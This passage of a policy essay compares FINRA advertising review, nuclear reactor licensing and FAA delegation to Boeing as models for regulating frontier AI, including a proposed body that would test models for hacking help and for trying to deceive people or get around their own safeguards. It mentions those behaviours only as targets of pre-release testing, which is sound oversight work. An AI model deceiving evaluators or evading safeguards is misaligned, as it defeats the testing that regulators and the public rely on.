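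The analysts don't check the facts either. In its letter on the seven-page report, FINRA notes that it assumes the firm has not misstated or omitted anything. So a favourable letter means only that the wording looks acceptable if the facts behind it are true. That is why a firm may describe its advertisement as "Reviewed by FINRA" or "FINRA Reviewed" but may not claim that FINRA approved it, or imply that FINRA endorses the firm or the investment. An accurate brochure can describe a bad investment, and many customers would take a regulator's approval of the brochure as approval of the investment.

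### One brochure, from draft to use

Suppose a small brokerage joined FINRA in June 2026 and wants to put an eight-page brochure about a mutual fund on its website. The draft opens with "Earn 8 percent a year, worry-free". The firm's principal deletes that line because it predicts performance and promises safety. She adds the fund's fees, main risks and past returns in the standard form, and signs the revised brochure on Monday 3 August. The firm files it with FINRA the same day, giving her name and the date it hopes to publish.

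The firm can publish from Monday 17 August, 10 business days after filing. But FINRA's review of advertisements filed before use took a median of 13 business days in 2025 and an average of 17. Its letter would arrive on 20 August at the median pace, or 26 August at the average. The rule doesn't require a new firm to wait for the letter, but a cautious firm would, because it is responsible for what it publishes and FINRA can punish it for a misleading brochure.

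This firm waits for FINRA's letter, which says that revisions are necessary because the brochure claims the fund "beat the market" without saying which market or over what period. The firm corrects the sentence and uploads the new version without paying a second filing fee, an option that FINRA's *Advertising Regulation* describes. FINRA writes back that the brochure now appears consistent with its standards, and the firm publishes it.

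If the brochure had included a ranking that the fund company invented, the firm would have had to wait before using it. After its first year, the firm could publish a brochure like this one and file it with FINRA up to 10 business days later. The firm would not have to file a brochure urging people to buy shares in a carmaker, though a principal would still have to sign it.

Advertisements probably spend much of the ordinary wait in a queue. A firm whose membership is still pending can ask for an expedited review, and if FINRA accepts the request, it normally answers within three business days. The expedited review costs $600 for the first 10 pages.

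### How well it works

FINRA reviewed 75,125 advertisements and sales communications in 2024, up from 64,841 in 2020. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a proposal to change the rule, reports that the average review time fell from 40 business days in 2023 to 17 in 2025 for material filed before use, and from 38 to 15 for material filed after use.

The same notice gives figures for how many filings the rule required from 2023 to 2025 and how many were "noncompliant", a term that covers technical errors as well as misleading claims.

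| Required filings, 2023–2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| of which from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| of which fund advertisements with self-made rankings | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

FINRA takes the 69 percent as a sign that reviewing new firms' material is worthwhile, and it probably is. But a principal at the firm had to approve each of those advertisements before filing it, so more than two-thirds of them passed in-house review with faults. A scheme that relies on AI developers to review their own models could fail in the same way, at least when the developer is new to the work.

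Ten percent of the much larger group that firms filed after use is about 17,000 advertisements that the public saw before FINRA found something wrong. A firm that took its full 10 days to file and then waited an average time for an answer could have run a faulty advertisement for five weeks in 2025 and almost ten weeks in 2023.

The first-year check also has a gap. Of the 339 firms that joined during those three years, only 45 percent filed any first-year advertising. Those that filed waited an average of 111 business days after joining, so much of the year had passed before FINRA saw anything. FINRA now proposes to start the year on the day a firm first files.

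A 2011 study of mutual fund advertising by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that when FINRA interpreted a rule in a new way, it often told only the firm whose advertisement had raised the question. Other firms could keep making the same mistake without knowing it. The GAO recommended that the SEC make sure FINRA told the whole industry. An AI reviewer could easily fail to share its new interpretations too, especially if it had to keep its findings about one company secret from the others.

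The worst results come from cryptocurrency. FINRA asked firms for the crypto material they had given ordinary investors between July and September 2022. In January 2024 it announced that about 70 percent of the communications it had examined contained potential substantive violations of Rule 2210 (Global Relay's *FINRA report* also covers this finding). Some firms had implied that crypto was as good as cash, or that the fund that protects customers of failed brokerages would cover it. FINRA had chosen these firms and this product because it was worried about them, and the violations were only "potential", so the figure doesn't show how common violations are in advertising generally. Crypto as such is not on the list of products whose advertisements firms must file, so FINRA had to ask for the material. A reviewer that works from a list of known products will tend to miss new ones, which in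 AI are likely to be the dangerous ones.

All these figures count faulty wording. They don't show how much money investors lost because of it, or how much FINRA's reviews saved them.

FINRA nevertheless wants less checking in advance. In July 2026 it proposed letting firms decide which retail communications need a principal's approval before use, based on risks such as the product's complexity and the writer's experience. One reason is that AI can produce advertisements faster than principals can read them. Firms would also file fund advertisements with self-made rankings after use instead of before. FINRA concedes that more investors might then act on false information before anyone corrects it, but it considers the risk small because only 13 percent of these filings were noncompliant. The comment period closed on 11 September. If the SEC approves the change, firms will have to file advertisements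 in advance only if they are new, are under a special order or are advertising security futures.

### What Hassabis wants to borrow

In July 2026, Hassabis published his plan for a US standards body modelled on FINRA. Like FINRA, it would answer to the federal government and get most of its money from the industry, an arrangement that FINRA's critics already dislike. He told Axios that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world.

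The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and label any model that scored above certain thresholds "frontier-class". It would raise or replace the thresholds as models improved, and it would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fell below them. Classifying models by ability is better than classifying them by size, since a small model can now do what only a huge one could a few years ago.

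At first, developers could choose to share a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Its staff would work with government agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its own safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

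The final stage of Hassabis's plan, a compulsory pass, goes well beyond what FINRA does with most advertisements. FINRA never sees many of them, and it sees most of the rest when they are already in use. Even a new firm can publish after 10 business days, whether or not FINRA has answered. Only fund advertisements with self-made rankings and advertisements for security futures must wait for FINRA's corrections, and FINRA wants to drop this requirement for the fund advertisements. The final stage is therefore approval regulation and has more in common with the FDA. Hassabis mainly takes the type of organisation from FINRA.

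Hassabis couldn't also copy FINRA's procedure of letting most advertisements run without prior review. FINRA can do this because a firm can take down a misleading advertisement, correct it and, if necessary, compensate the customers who believed it. Hassabis expects developers to work with his proposed body on serious weaknesses found after release, but that would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded. The voluntary stage is therefore riskier for open-weight models, because a developer could get a bad result and publish the weights anyway.

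Hassabis's timetable also looks tight. In 2025, FINRA took an average of more than three weeks to answer a firm about material filed before use, although part of that was time spent in the queue. Hassabis would give his reviewers at most 30 days to examine one of the world's most capable models, and "up to 30 days" would allow a developer to submit it the week before release. He also wants the body to update its tests perhaps every three months, whereas FINRA needed more than nine years to get SEC approval for its exception for projected returns. An AI body could keep to that schedule only if it could change its tests without asking its supervisor each time.

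FINRA limits what firms may say about its reviews so that customers don't mistake them for a seal of quality. Hassabis, by contrast, hopes that the "frontier" label will carry prestige and so encourage developers to take part. The label might do that, but the public could easily read it as a promise of safety, and the review body would need a rule like FINRA's to prevent that.

### The White House version

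The plan won support quickly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed the plan. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who generally opposes licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

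The Trump administration was already working on something similar. Claims Journal reported that by 20 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Developers had complained that the government was making up its rules as it went, after the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models and the changes officials requested before OpenAI's next release. The proposal was meant to give developers more certainty. It was also meant to give a larger part in setting the standards to Silicon Valley and Wall Street, which was worried about AI-assisted hacking.

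Kahn explains that the SEC, though it looks like an odd supervisor for AI laboratories, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to give powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it. Even FINRA, Kahn adds, has had to defend its powers against constitutional challenges. In July the administration had not decided what tests the new regulator would require, who would pay for it or exactly what the SEC would do, and President Trump had not yet seen the plan.

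Officials drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft circulated inside the administration for some weeks but, as the headline indicates, has stalled. Hassabis had hoped the new body would be operating before the end of 2026.

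## How is a nuclear plant licensed, and what has licensing missed?

A reactor meltdown can permanently damage nearby towns, unlike a misleading broker advertisement, which can be withdrawn. A company therefore needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, before it builds a reactor and again before it runs one. Government inspectors then work at the plant for as long as it operates.

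### Three routes to a licence

The oldest route, under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, has two steps. An electricity company first applies for a construction permit, describing the site, the main features of the design, the accidents the plant must survive and the likely effects on the environment. The design can still have gaps, which the company fills during construction. It then applies for an operating licence with a final safety analysis, and it can't load fuel until the NRC grants that licence. Nearly every reactor now running in the United States was licensed this way.

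Under two-step licensing, a company spends most of its money before it gets the final decision. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant, east of New York City, in 1984. By then the NRC required detailed emergency plans, but the county had decided that people could not evacuate Long Island safely and refused to help with a plan. The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, but the company had already agreed with the state to close the plant. Shoreham had cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

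In the same year the NRC created Part 52, a licensing process that settles more questions before construction. A reactor maker can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and an electricity company can get a site approved before choosing a reactor. The company then applies for a combined licence, which covers both building and running the plant, without having to reargue what the NRC has already settled. Before loading fuel, it must show through specified inspections and tests that it built the plant the licence describes. But the applicant needs a nearly complete design at the start, and a builder who later departs from it may have to stop work and ask for an amendment.

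The NRC wrote both sets of rules largely for big reactors cooled by ordinary water. Many newer designs don't fit them, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and in 2019 Congress told the agency to write a framework for any type of reactor. That framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional. It is less prescriptive, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), so a company has more freedom over how to make its plant safe. The company uses a risk analysis to show which parts of the plant matter most for safety.

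### Inside a review

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied in December 2016 for certification of a small reactor that cools itself by natural circulation, without pumps. The application was 12,000 pages long, and NuScale gave the NRC's auditors access to more than two million other pages, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020). NuScale said that developing the information for the application took over $500 million and two million hours of labour (World Nuclear News, *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*).

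In a review of this kind, the staff divide the application among specialists, who send the company written questions, audit its calculations and run some of their own. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) examines how this went with NuScale's application. NuScale had not finished designing its pipes when it applied, and tests of a new emergency cooling valve made it change the design halfway through the review. The staff kept a list of 29 especially hard issues. One was that emergency cooling might have left some of the water without boron, which operators dissolve in it to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. Water without boron could have restarted the reaction. The staff finished in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned, though the work overran the agency's internal estimates along the way.

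Congress also wanted experts outside the staff to review applications, a job done by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee reads the application and the staff's conclusions, questions the applicant and the staff, and writes to the commissioners. Like the FDA's outside committees, it can advise but not veto. In July 2020 it supported certifying NuScale's design but pointed to unfinished work, including on the boron problem and the steam generators. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, six years after the application, and left a later applicant to prove that the steam generators were stable. Fortune (2023) counted it as the seventh design cleared for use in the United States, but NuScale still had no permission to build one at any site.

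Every construction permit requires a hearing, even if nobody objects, in which the commissioners check whether the staff's review was good enough. People who live near the site can also ask for a contested hearing. They must raise a specific dispute, such as an error in the flood calculations, and a panel of judges decides it. Opponents seldom stop a plant this way, but they get answers on the record from both the company and the staff, which no outsider gets from a FINRA review.

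### How safe is safe enough?

The NRC has to find "reasonable assurance" of "adequate protection" of public health and safety under any of the three routes. Neither Congress nor the NRC has defined that standard numerically. The standard allows some risk, and in practice the NRC presumes that a plant that meets its regulations is safe enough. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the agency may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it may weigh them for improvements beyond that. The FDA approves dangerous cancer drugs because they help very sick people, but the NRC has not traditionally accepted a more dangerous reactor in exchange for more electricity. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 to speed up nuclear licensing, directs the NRC to regulate efficiently and with the benefits of nuclear power in mind. No court has yet decided how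 much that changes.

The older rules name certain accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and require equipment to cope with each. A probabilistic risk assessment asks in addition how likely each accident is. It starts with an event that could lead to trouble and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. Take a simplified plant that loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails one time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity and fails one time in 20. The core overheats only if all three fail:

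0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000001 per year

That is once in a million years. Analysts repeat this calculation for every chain of failures they can think of and add up the results. The NRC's benchmark, a goal and not a legal limit, is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the diesels and the pump are all in the basement, and once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside supply and disables all three. The core then overheats about once in 1,000 years, a thousand times as often as first calculated, even though every number in that calculation was right. Analysts call this a common-cause failure. They try to find such links and include them, but they can miss one.

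Five large power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) have melted down or exploded in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the NRC's benchmark. The count mixes good and bad designs under very different regulators, so it doesn't refute the estimate for any particular plant, but it is a reason to be wary of very small risk estimates.

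### One refusal and three permits

| Applicant | What it asked for | Applied | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, first design | Design certification | December 2016 | Yes, January 2023 | 6 years |
| Oklo, Idaho | Combined licence | March 2020 | No, January 2022 | 22 months |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | Construction permit | March 2024 | Yes, March 2026 | Just under 24 months |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River | Construction permit | May 2025 | Yes, September 2026 | About 16 months |
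| Dow and X-energy, Texas | Construction permit | March 2025 | Yes, November 2026 | About 19 months |

Oklo, a California start-up, applied to build one very small reactor. The NRC's staff found large gaps in the application but accepted it instead of sending it back, and gave themselves five months to get the missing information. They mainly wanted to know how Oklo had identified the worst credible accident. Oklo maintained that its reactor needed no safety-grade equipment to control the reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material, but the staff could not see how it had reached that conclusion. Oklo asked for a pause, then sent two reports that the staff judged too vague to review. The NRC rejected the application in *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), citing Oklo's repeated failures to supply information, and left the company free to apply again.

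The NRC had not found the reactor dangerous, so it is hard to say whether this was a false refusal. The NRC staff might have saved everyone time by rejecting the application in the first few months, as the FDA can with an incomplete one. An AI developer with an unusual model could have a similar dispute, convinced that the reviewer's questions are meant for older designs.

TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, did much better with its sodium-cooled reactor. The NRC (2026) reports that its staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months and that the permit was the first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. The agency decided five months before its original target of August 2026, but three months after its revised target of the end of 2025 (American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*). The formal review for Clinch River in Tennessee took 14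 months, four fewer than planned (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). The Texas project kept to its 18-month schedule.

These reviews are much faster than NuScale's, but they are for construction permits, and each company needs a separate operating licence before its reactor can run. The review times also exclude earlier work. TerraPower had spent years in talks with the NRC before it applied, and the Tennessee Valley Authority already had an approved site and chose a reactor that draws on an earlier licensed design. A permit also doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. The Authority has announced no construction date, and Dow has not yet decided whether to build its four reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

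### The push for speed

The ADVANCE Act shortened some reviews by setting a 25-month timetable for a combined licence when the design already has approval and the site is at or beside an existing plant. In Executive Order 14300, issued on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Utility Dive reported that a construction or operating application could take 30 months or longer at the time.

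The NRC was already getting faster. In May 2025 it approved a larger NuScale design two months ahead of a schedule it had set before the order. The order has since changed much of the process. A rule from October 2026 lets companies use results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested, as long as they explain how the commercial plant differs. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the rule was the first major change to the reactor rules finalised under the order.

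A second rule speeds up contested hearings, which often took years. Judges used to wait for the staff to finish their review, but now they will start as soon as practicable after admitting a dispute. The NRC expects to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). This seems sensible, since it saves time by running the two checks at once without dropping either.

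A third rule, which the NRC announced on 12 November, is harder to judge. It confines the advisory committee to safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports it, and the staff had already found with NuScale that fewer meetings on minor chapters left more time for the hard ones. The risk is in deciding beforehand what counts as novel. In July, Democrats in Congress had objected to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews (Patteson's *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026)).

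The largest package of changes, which covers licensing and oversight of existing and new plants, was still a proposal in September. In a letter that month, released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They wrote that they support an efficient regulator but doubt that the NRC has worked out the combined effect of so many changes. They also asked what would make the NRC restore a rule it had removed. The question is fair because none of the reactors with new permits has started up, and it may be many years before anyone knows whether the faster reviews missed something.

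### After start-up

An operating licence lasts 40 years at first, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time. The agency normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each site. They walk the plant, watch tests and read the repair records. Specialists also visit to examine particular systems. The NRC grades problems from green to red by their effect on risk. A plant with worse grades gets more inspections, and the agency can order it to shut down.

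The owner may change the plant without prior approval if the change would raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident only minimally, if at all. It must keep a written analysis of each of these changes, which inspectors can read. Bigger changes need a licence amendment. The owner can therefore make small repairs without reopening the whole licence, but can't avoid review of a redesign by calling it a repair.

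Inspection is also changing. In February 2026 the NRC's staff recommended a new programme that could cut direct inspection hours at a typical plant by 38 percent, and security inspections by about half, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Murray and Kaptur wrote that the agency had "rebaselined" its oversight by September. Inspection need not get worse with fewer hours if the NRC spends them in the right places, but it has misjudged where to spend them before.

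### Accidents that licensing did not prevent

The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had been in commercial service for three months when, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactivity, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray delivers.

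The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time. The reactor's maker and the NRC both knew about it, but neither made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the NRC had focused on granting licences and on large pipe breaks, and had given too little attention to small leaks, operators' training and experience from running plants. A 1975 risk assessment for the NRC had already suggested that small leaks were the greater danger. FINRA had a milder failure to pass on information when it told only one firm about a new reading of its rules.

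The Davis-Besse plant nearly had an accident in 2002. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in a nozzle on the reactor's lid and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. In August 2001, the NRC had warned owners of such plants about cracked nozzles and wanted inspections by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time. The NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002, and workers found the hole in March.

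The agency's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to spare FirstEnergy the cost. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office added that inspectors had known about the leaking acid but hadn't understood what it meant, and that the NRC had inspected less because it considered the company a good performer. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, yet it still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. So the failure was by resident inspectors who had full access and officials who had a risk assessment.

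The worst case was in Japan, where a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for less than 6 metres. The water flooded the electrical equipment and most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power at the site, and that the regulator had not made the company act. In 2008 TEPCO had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission described it as captured by the companies it was meant to control.

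### Who controls the commission?

To separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the regulator. The President chose the NRC's five commissioners but could not dismiss them over policy. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, the first such dismissal in the agency's history. The White House also moved some of the NRC's authority to the Energy Department and began reviewing the NRC's draft rules (Camacho 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). An official who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy told people at a meeting to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed.

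On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about another agency, that the President may dismiss the heads of agencies like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at will. Jud Mathews, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) that accidents are now more likely unless others make up for the NRC's lost independence. Courts can still strike down an unlawful licence, but they act late and know little about reactors. Mathews thinks companies have relied on a cautious regulator for so long that many can no longer judge risk well themselves, and he would like insurers to charge more to those that don't take on this work.

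Shortly before the ruling, Acharya (2026) reported that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, had said that "independence does not mean isolation" and that faster licensing has not compromised safety. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this isn't necessarily a problem.

The NRC's independence did not prevent Three Mile Island or the hole at Davis-Besse. But at Davis-Besse the NRC gave way on safety to save a company money, and a President who can fire commissioners and wants reactors built quickly adds to the pressure to do so again. Fukushima suggests that such pressure can end in a meltdown. For AI, the ruling means that a new federal reviewer would probably answer to the President too, however Congress described it.

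### Plants that cost too much

Critics of nuclear regulation point out that American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders from the 1970s onwards, and that many of the plants they completed cost several times the first estimate. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that changing regulations had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a plant. New rules often arrived during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work while interest on their loans mounted.

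There were other causes too. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and many utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues examined decades of American construction costs and found that safety rules explained only part of the rise, and that building sites had also become much less productive than the industry expected.

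Part 52 was supposed to stop the rules from shifting during construction. Its first big test was two pairs of reactors whose combined licences the NRC granted in 2012. At Vogtle in Georgia, the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, and the reactors started seven years late. The owners of the other pair, at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Licensing added some delay. At Vogtle, builders laid steel reinforcement that didn't match the approved design and waited months for an amendment before pouring concrete. But most of the other problems are hard to blame on the NRC. Construction had begun before the detailed engineering was complete, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and Westinghouse, the designer, went bankrupt.

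NuScale's first customers, a group of Utah towns and utilities, dropped their project in November 2023, ten months after the design was certified. The expected price of the electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Certification had not made the plant affordable, but the $500 million NuScale spent on its application before selling a single reactor is a cost of regulation. Companies that can't raise that much never apply, so they don't appear in any count of refusals.

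### Permission in stages for model weights

An AI regulator could adapt Part 50's two permissions, granting one for hosted access and a later one for publishing the weights. Anthony Barrett recommended a similar sequence to NTIA, and some proposals would also require a permit before training. The NRC similarly lets a new reactor run tests at low power before full operation. During the hosted stage, reviewers could fine-tune the model to see whether its refusals survived. A developer that was denied permission to publish would usually lose less than Shoreham's owner did, because it could still offer hosted access.

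Offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights is only an imperfect equivalent of running a reactor at low power. A reactor at low power is the same machine that will later run at full power, but users of a hosted model never have its weights, so months without problems would be little evidence of what people might do once they could alter them.

Nuclear risk assessment would be harder to apply to model weights. Engineers have decades of records showing how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records of how often fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. The safeguards would also tend to fail together, because anyone who downloads the weights escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans at once, much as one flood disables every generator in a basement.

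The NRC's rule for small changes looks more useful, since a regulator could let minor fine-tunes of an approved model go ahead without a new review. But the NRC can rely on plant owners to judge their own changes because it knows who they are, can read their analysis and can punish them if it is wrong. A developer that makes and publishes its own fine-tunes could accept those terms, but a stranger who downloads the weights has not agreed to them.

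Continuing inspection depends on the same relationship. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes at plants across the country, and their owners had to comply or risk their licences. If someone found a serious hacking ability in a model a year after its weights were published, an AI regulator could not give such an order to the strangers running it. It could still warn the likely victims and test the next model for that ability before release.

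## Who does the reviewing, and who pays them?

Testing a new model for dangerous hacking abilities takes people who understand how such models work, and most of them are employed by the companies that build the models. The FDA, FINRA and the NRC have a milder version of this problem. They recruit many of their experts from the industries they review, and those industries pay for much of the reviewing.

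### Staff and budgets

| Reviewer | Staff | Share of budget from the reviewed industry |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Nearly 20,000 before it cut about 3,500 jobs in 2025 | Almost half overall, about two-thirds for human drugs |
| FINRA | About 4,200, perhaps fewer since a voluntary buyout in 2025 | Most |
| NRC | About 2,800 before several hundred people left from 2025 onwards | More than four-fifths |

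The FDA assigns each new drug to a team that usually includes a doctor, a toxicologist, a pharmacologist, a chemist and a statistician. In fiscal year 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. The FDA may collect these fees only if Congress keeps the agency's funding above a set minimum, so the fees can't simply replace taxpayer money.

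When the health department announced the FDA job cuts in spring 2025, it said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. But the cuts included people who arranged advisory meetings and booked inspectors' travel, and the agency soon had to call some staff back. Experienced reviewers also left. An AI review office could lose much of its capacity in the same way without dismissing any testers.

FINRA's staff are mostly examiners, lawyers and market analysts. InvestmentNews's company profile, *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, puts their number at more than 4,200. FINRA requires its regulatory staff to take the same qualification exams as the people they supervise (FINRA, 2026). Most of its money comes from three fees, based on a firm's revenue, trading and number of registered staff, according to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*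 (2026). FINRA reports that work for other regulators brought in another 17 percent of its operating revenue in 2025. It projected operating expenses of $1.224 billion for 2026, about 10 percent below its 2025 budget.

The NRC employs mainly engineers and scientists, some of whom learned the work on the Navy's reactors. It has traditionally moved resident inspectors to a new site after about seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. It charges applicants by the hour, at a rate of $318 in fiscal year 2025. In October 2025 it cut the rate to $148 for companies seeking approval for advanced reactors. Because billing is hourly, an applicant pays more if its application is poor or its reviewer is slow.

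All three also take outside advice. The FDA checks its advisory committee members for financial ties to the companies concerned, but can waive a conflict if it needs the person's expertise. The NRC's reactor committee has at most 15 members. Many of FINRA's advisers are from its member firms.

A company can't choose its reviewer in any of these regimes. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's questions can't take its $4.7 million to a more agreeable agency. That makes industry funding much less dangerous than it would be if reviewers had to compete for customers.

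### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the industry supplies many of the reviewers as well as the money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before passengers can fly in it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so for decades it has delegated some checks to people outside the agency. Under a 2005 rule, a manufacturer can run a unit of these reviewers. They stay on the company's payroll but act for the FAA. When one of them finds that a part meets the rules, the finding counts as the agency's own. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members by the late 2010s, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

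In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines sat further forward and higher, and in some manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. At first MCAS could act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two different kinds of sensor agreed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The new version relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could activate repeatedly.

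The FAA at first kept much of the certification work for its own engineers, but it gradually handed most of it to Boeing's unit. A panel of regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood the revised MCAS, partly because Boeing had not updated key documents. Boeing had also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that members of the delegated unit knew about this and did not tell the FAA.

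The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

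Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can also deceive an agency that does all its own checks. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation and doubted that the plane would have been safer if the FAA had done everything itself. But delegation meant that Boeing's engineers were supposed to act for the FAA while their employer was in a hurry. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of the unit's members who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

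In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each person a company appoints to its unit, and the agency can fine managers who interfere with the unit's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical new system before delegating that part of the review. These changes respond fairly directly to what went wrong with MCAS. But in 2024 an expert panel set up by the law found that Boeing's arrangements still made it possible to retaliate against members of the unit.

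An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reasons as the FAA. A developer's safety staff know the model best and can test it while it is still in training. But they may also own shares in the company, and their colleagues may already have announced the launch date. One part of the Boeing problem would be easier to solve with weights. The FAA lost track of a system that changed during certification, but a reviewer can detect a change to even one number in the weights by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file it tested with that of the file the developer publishes.

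### Amodei's version of the FAA

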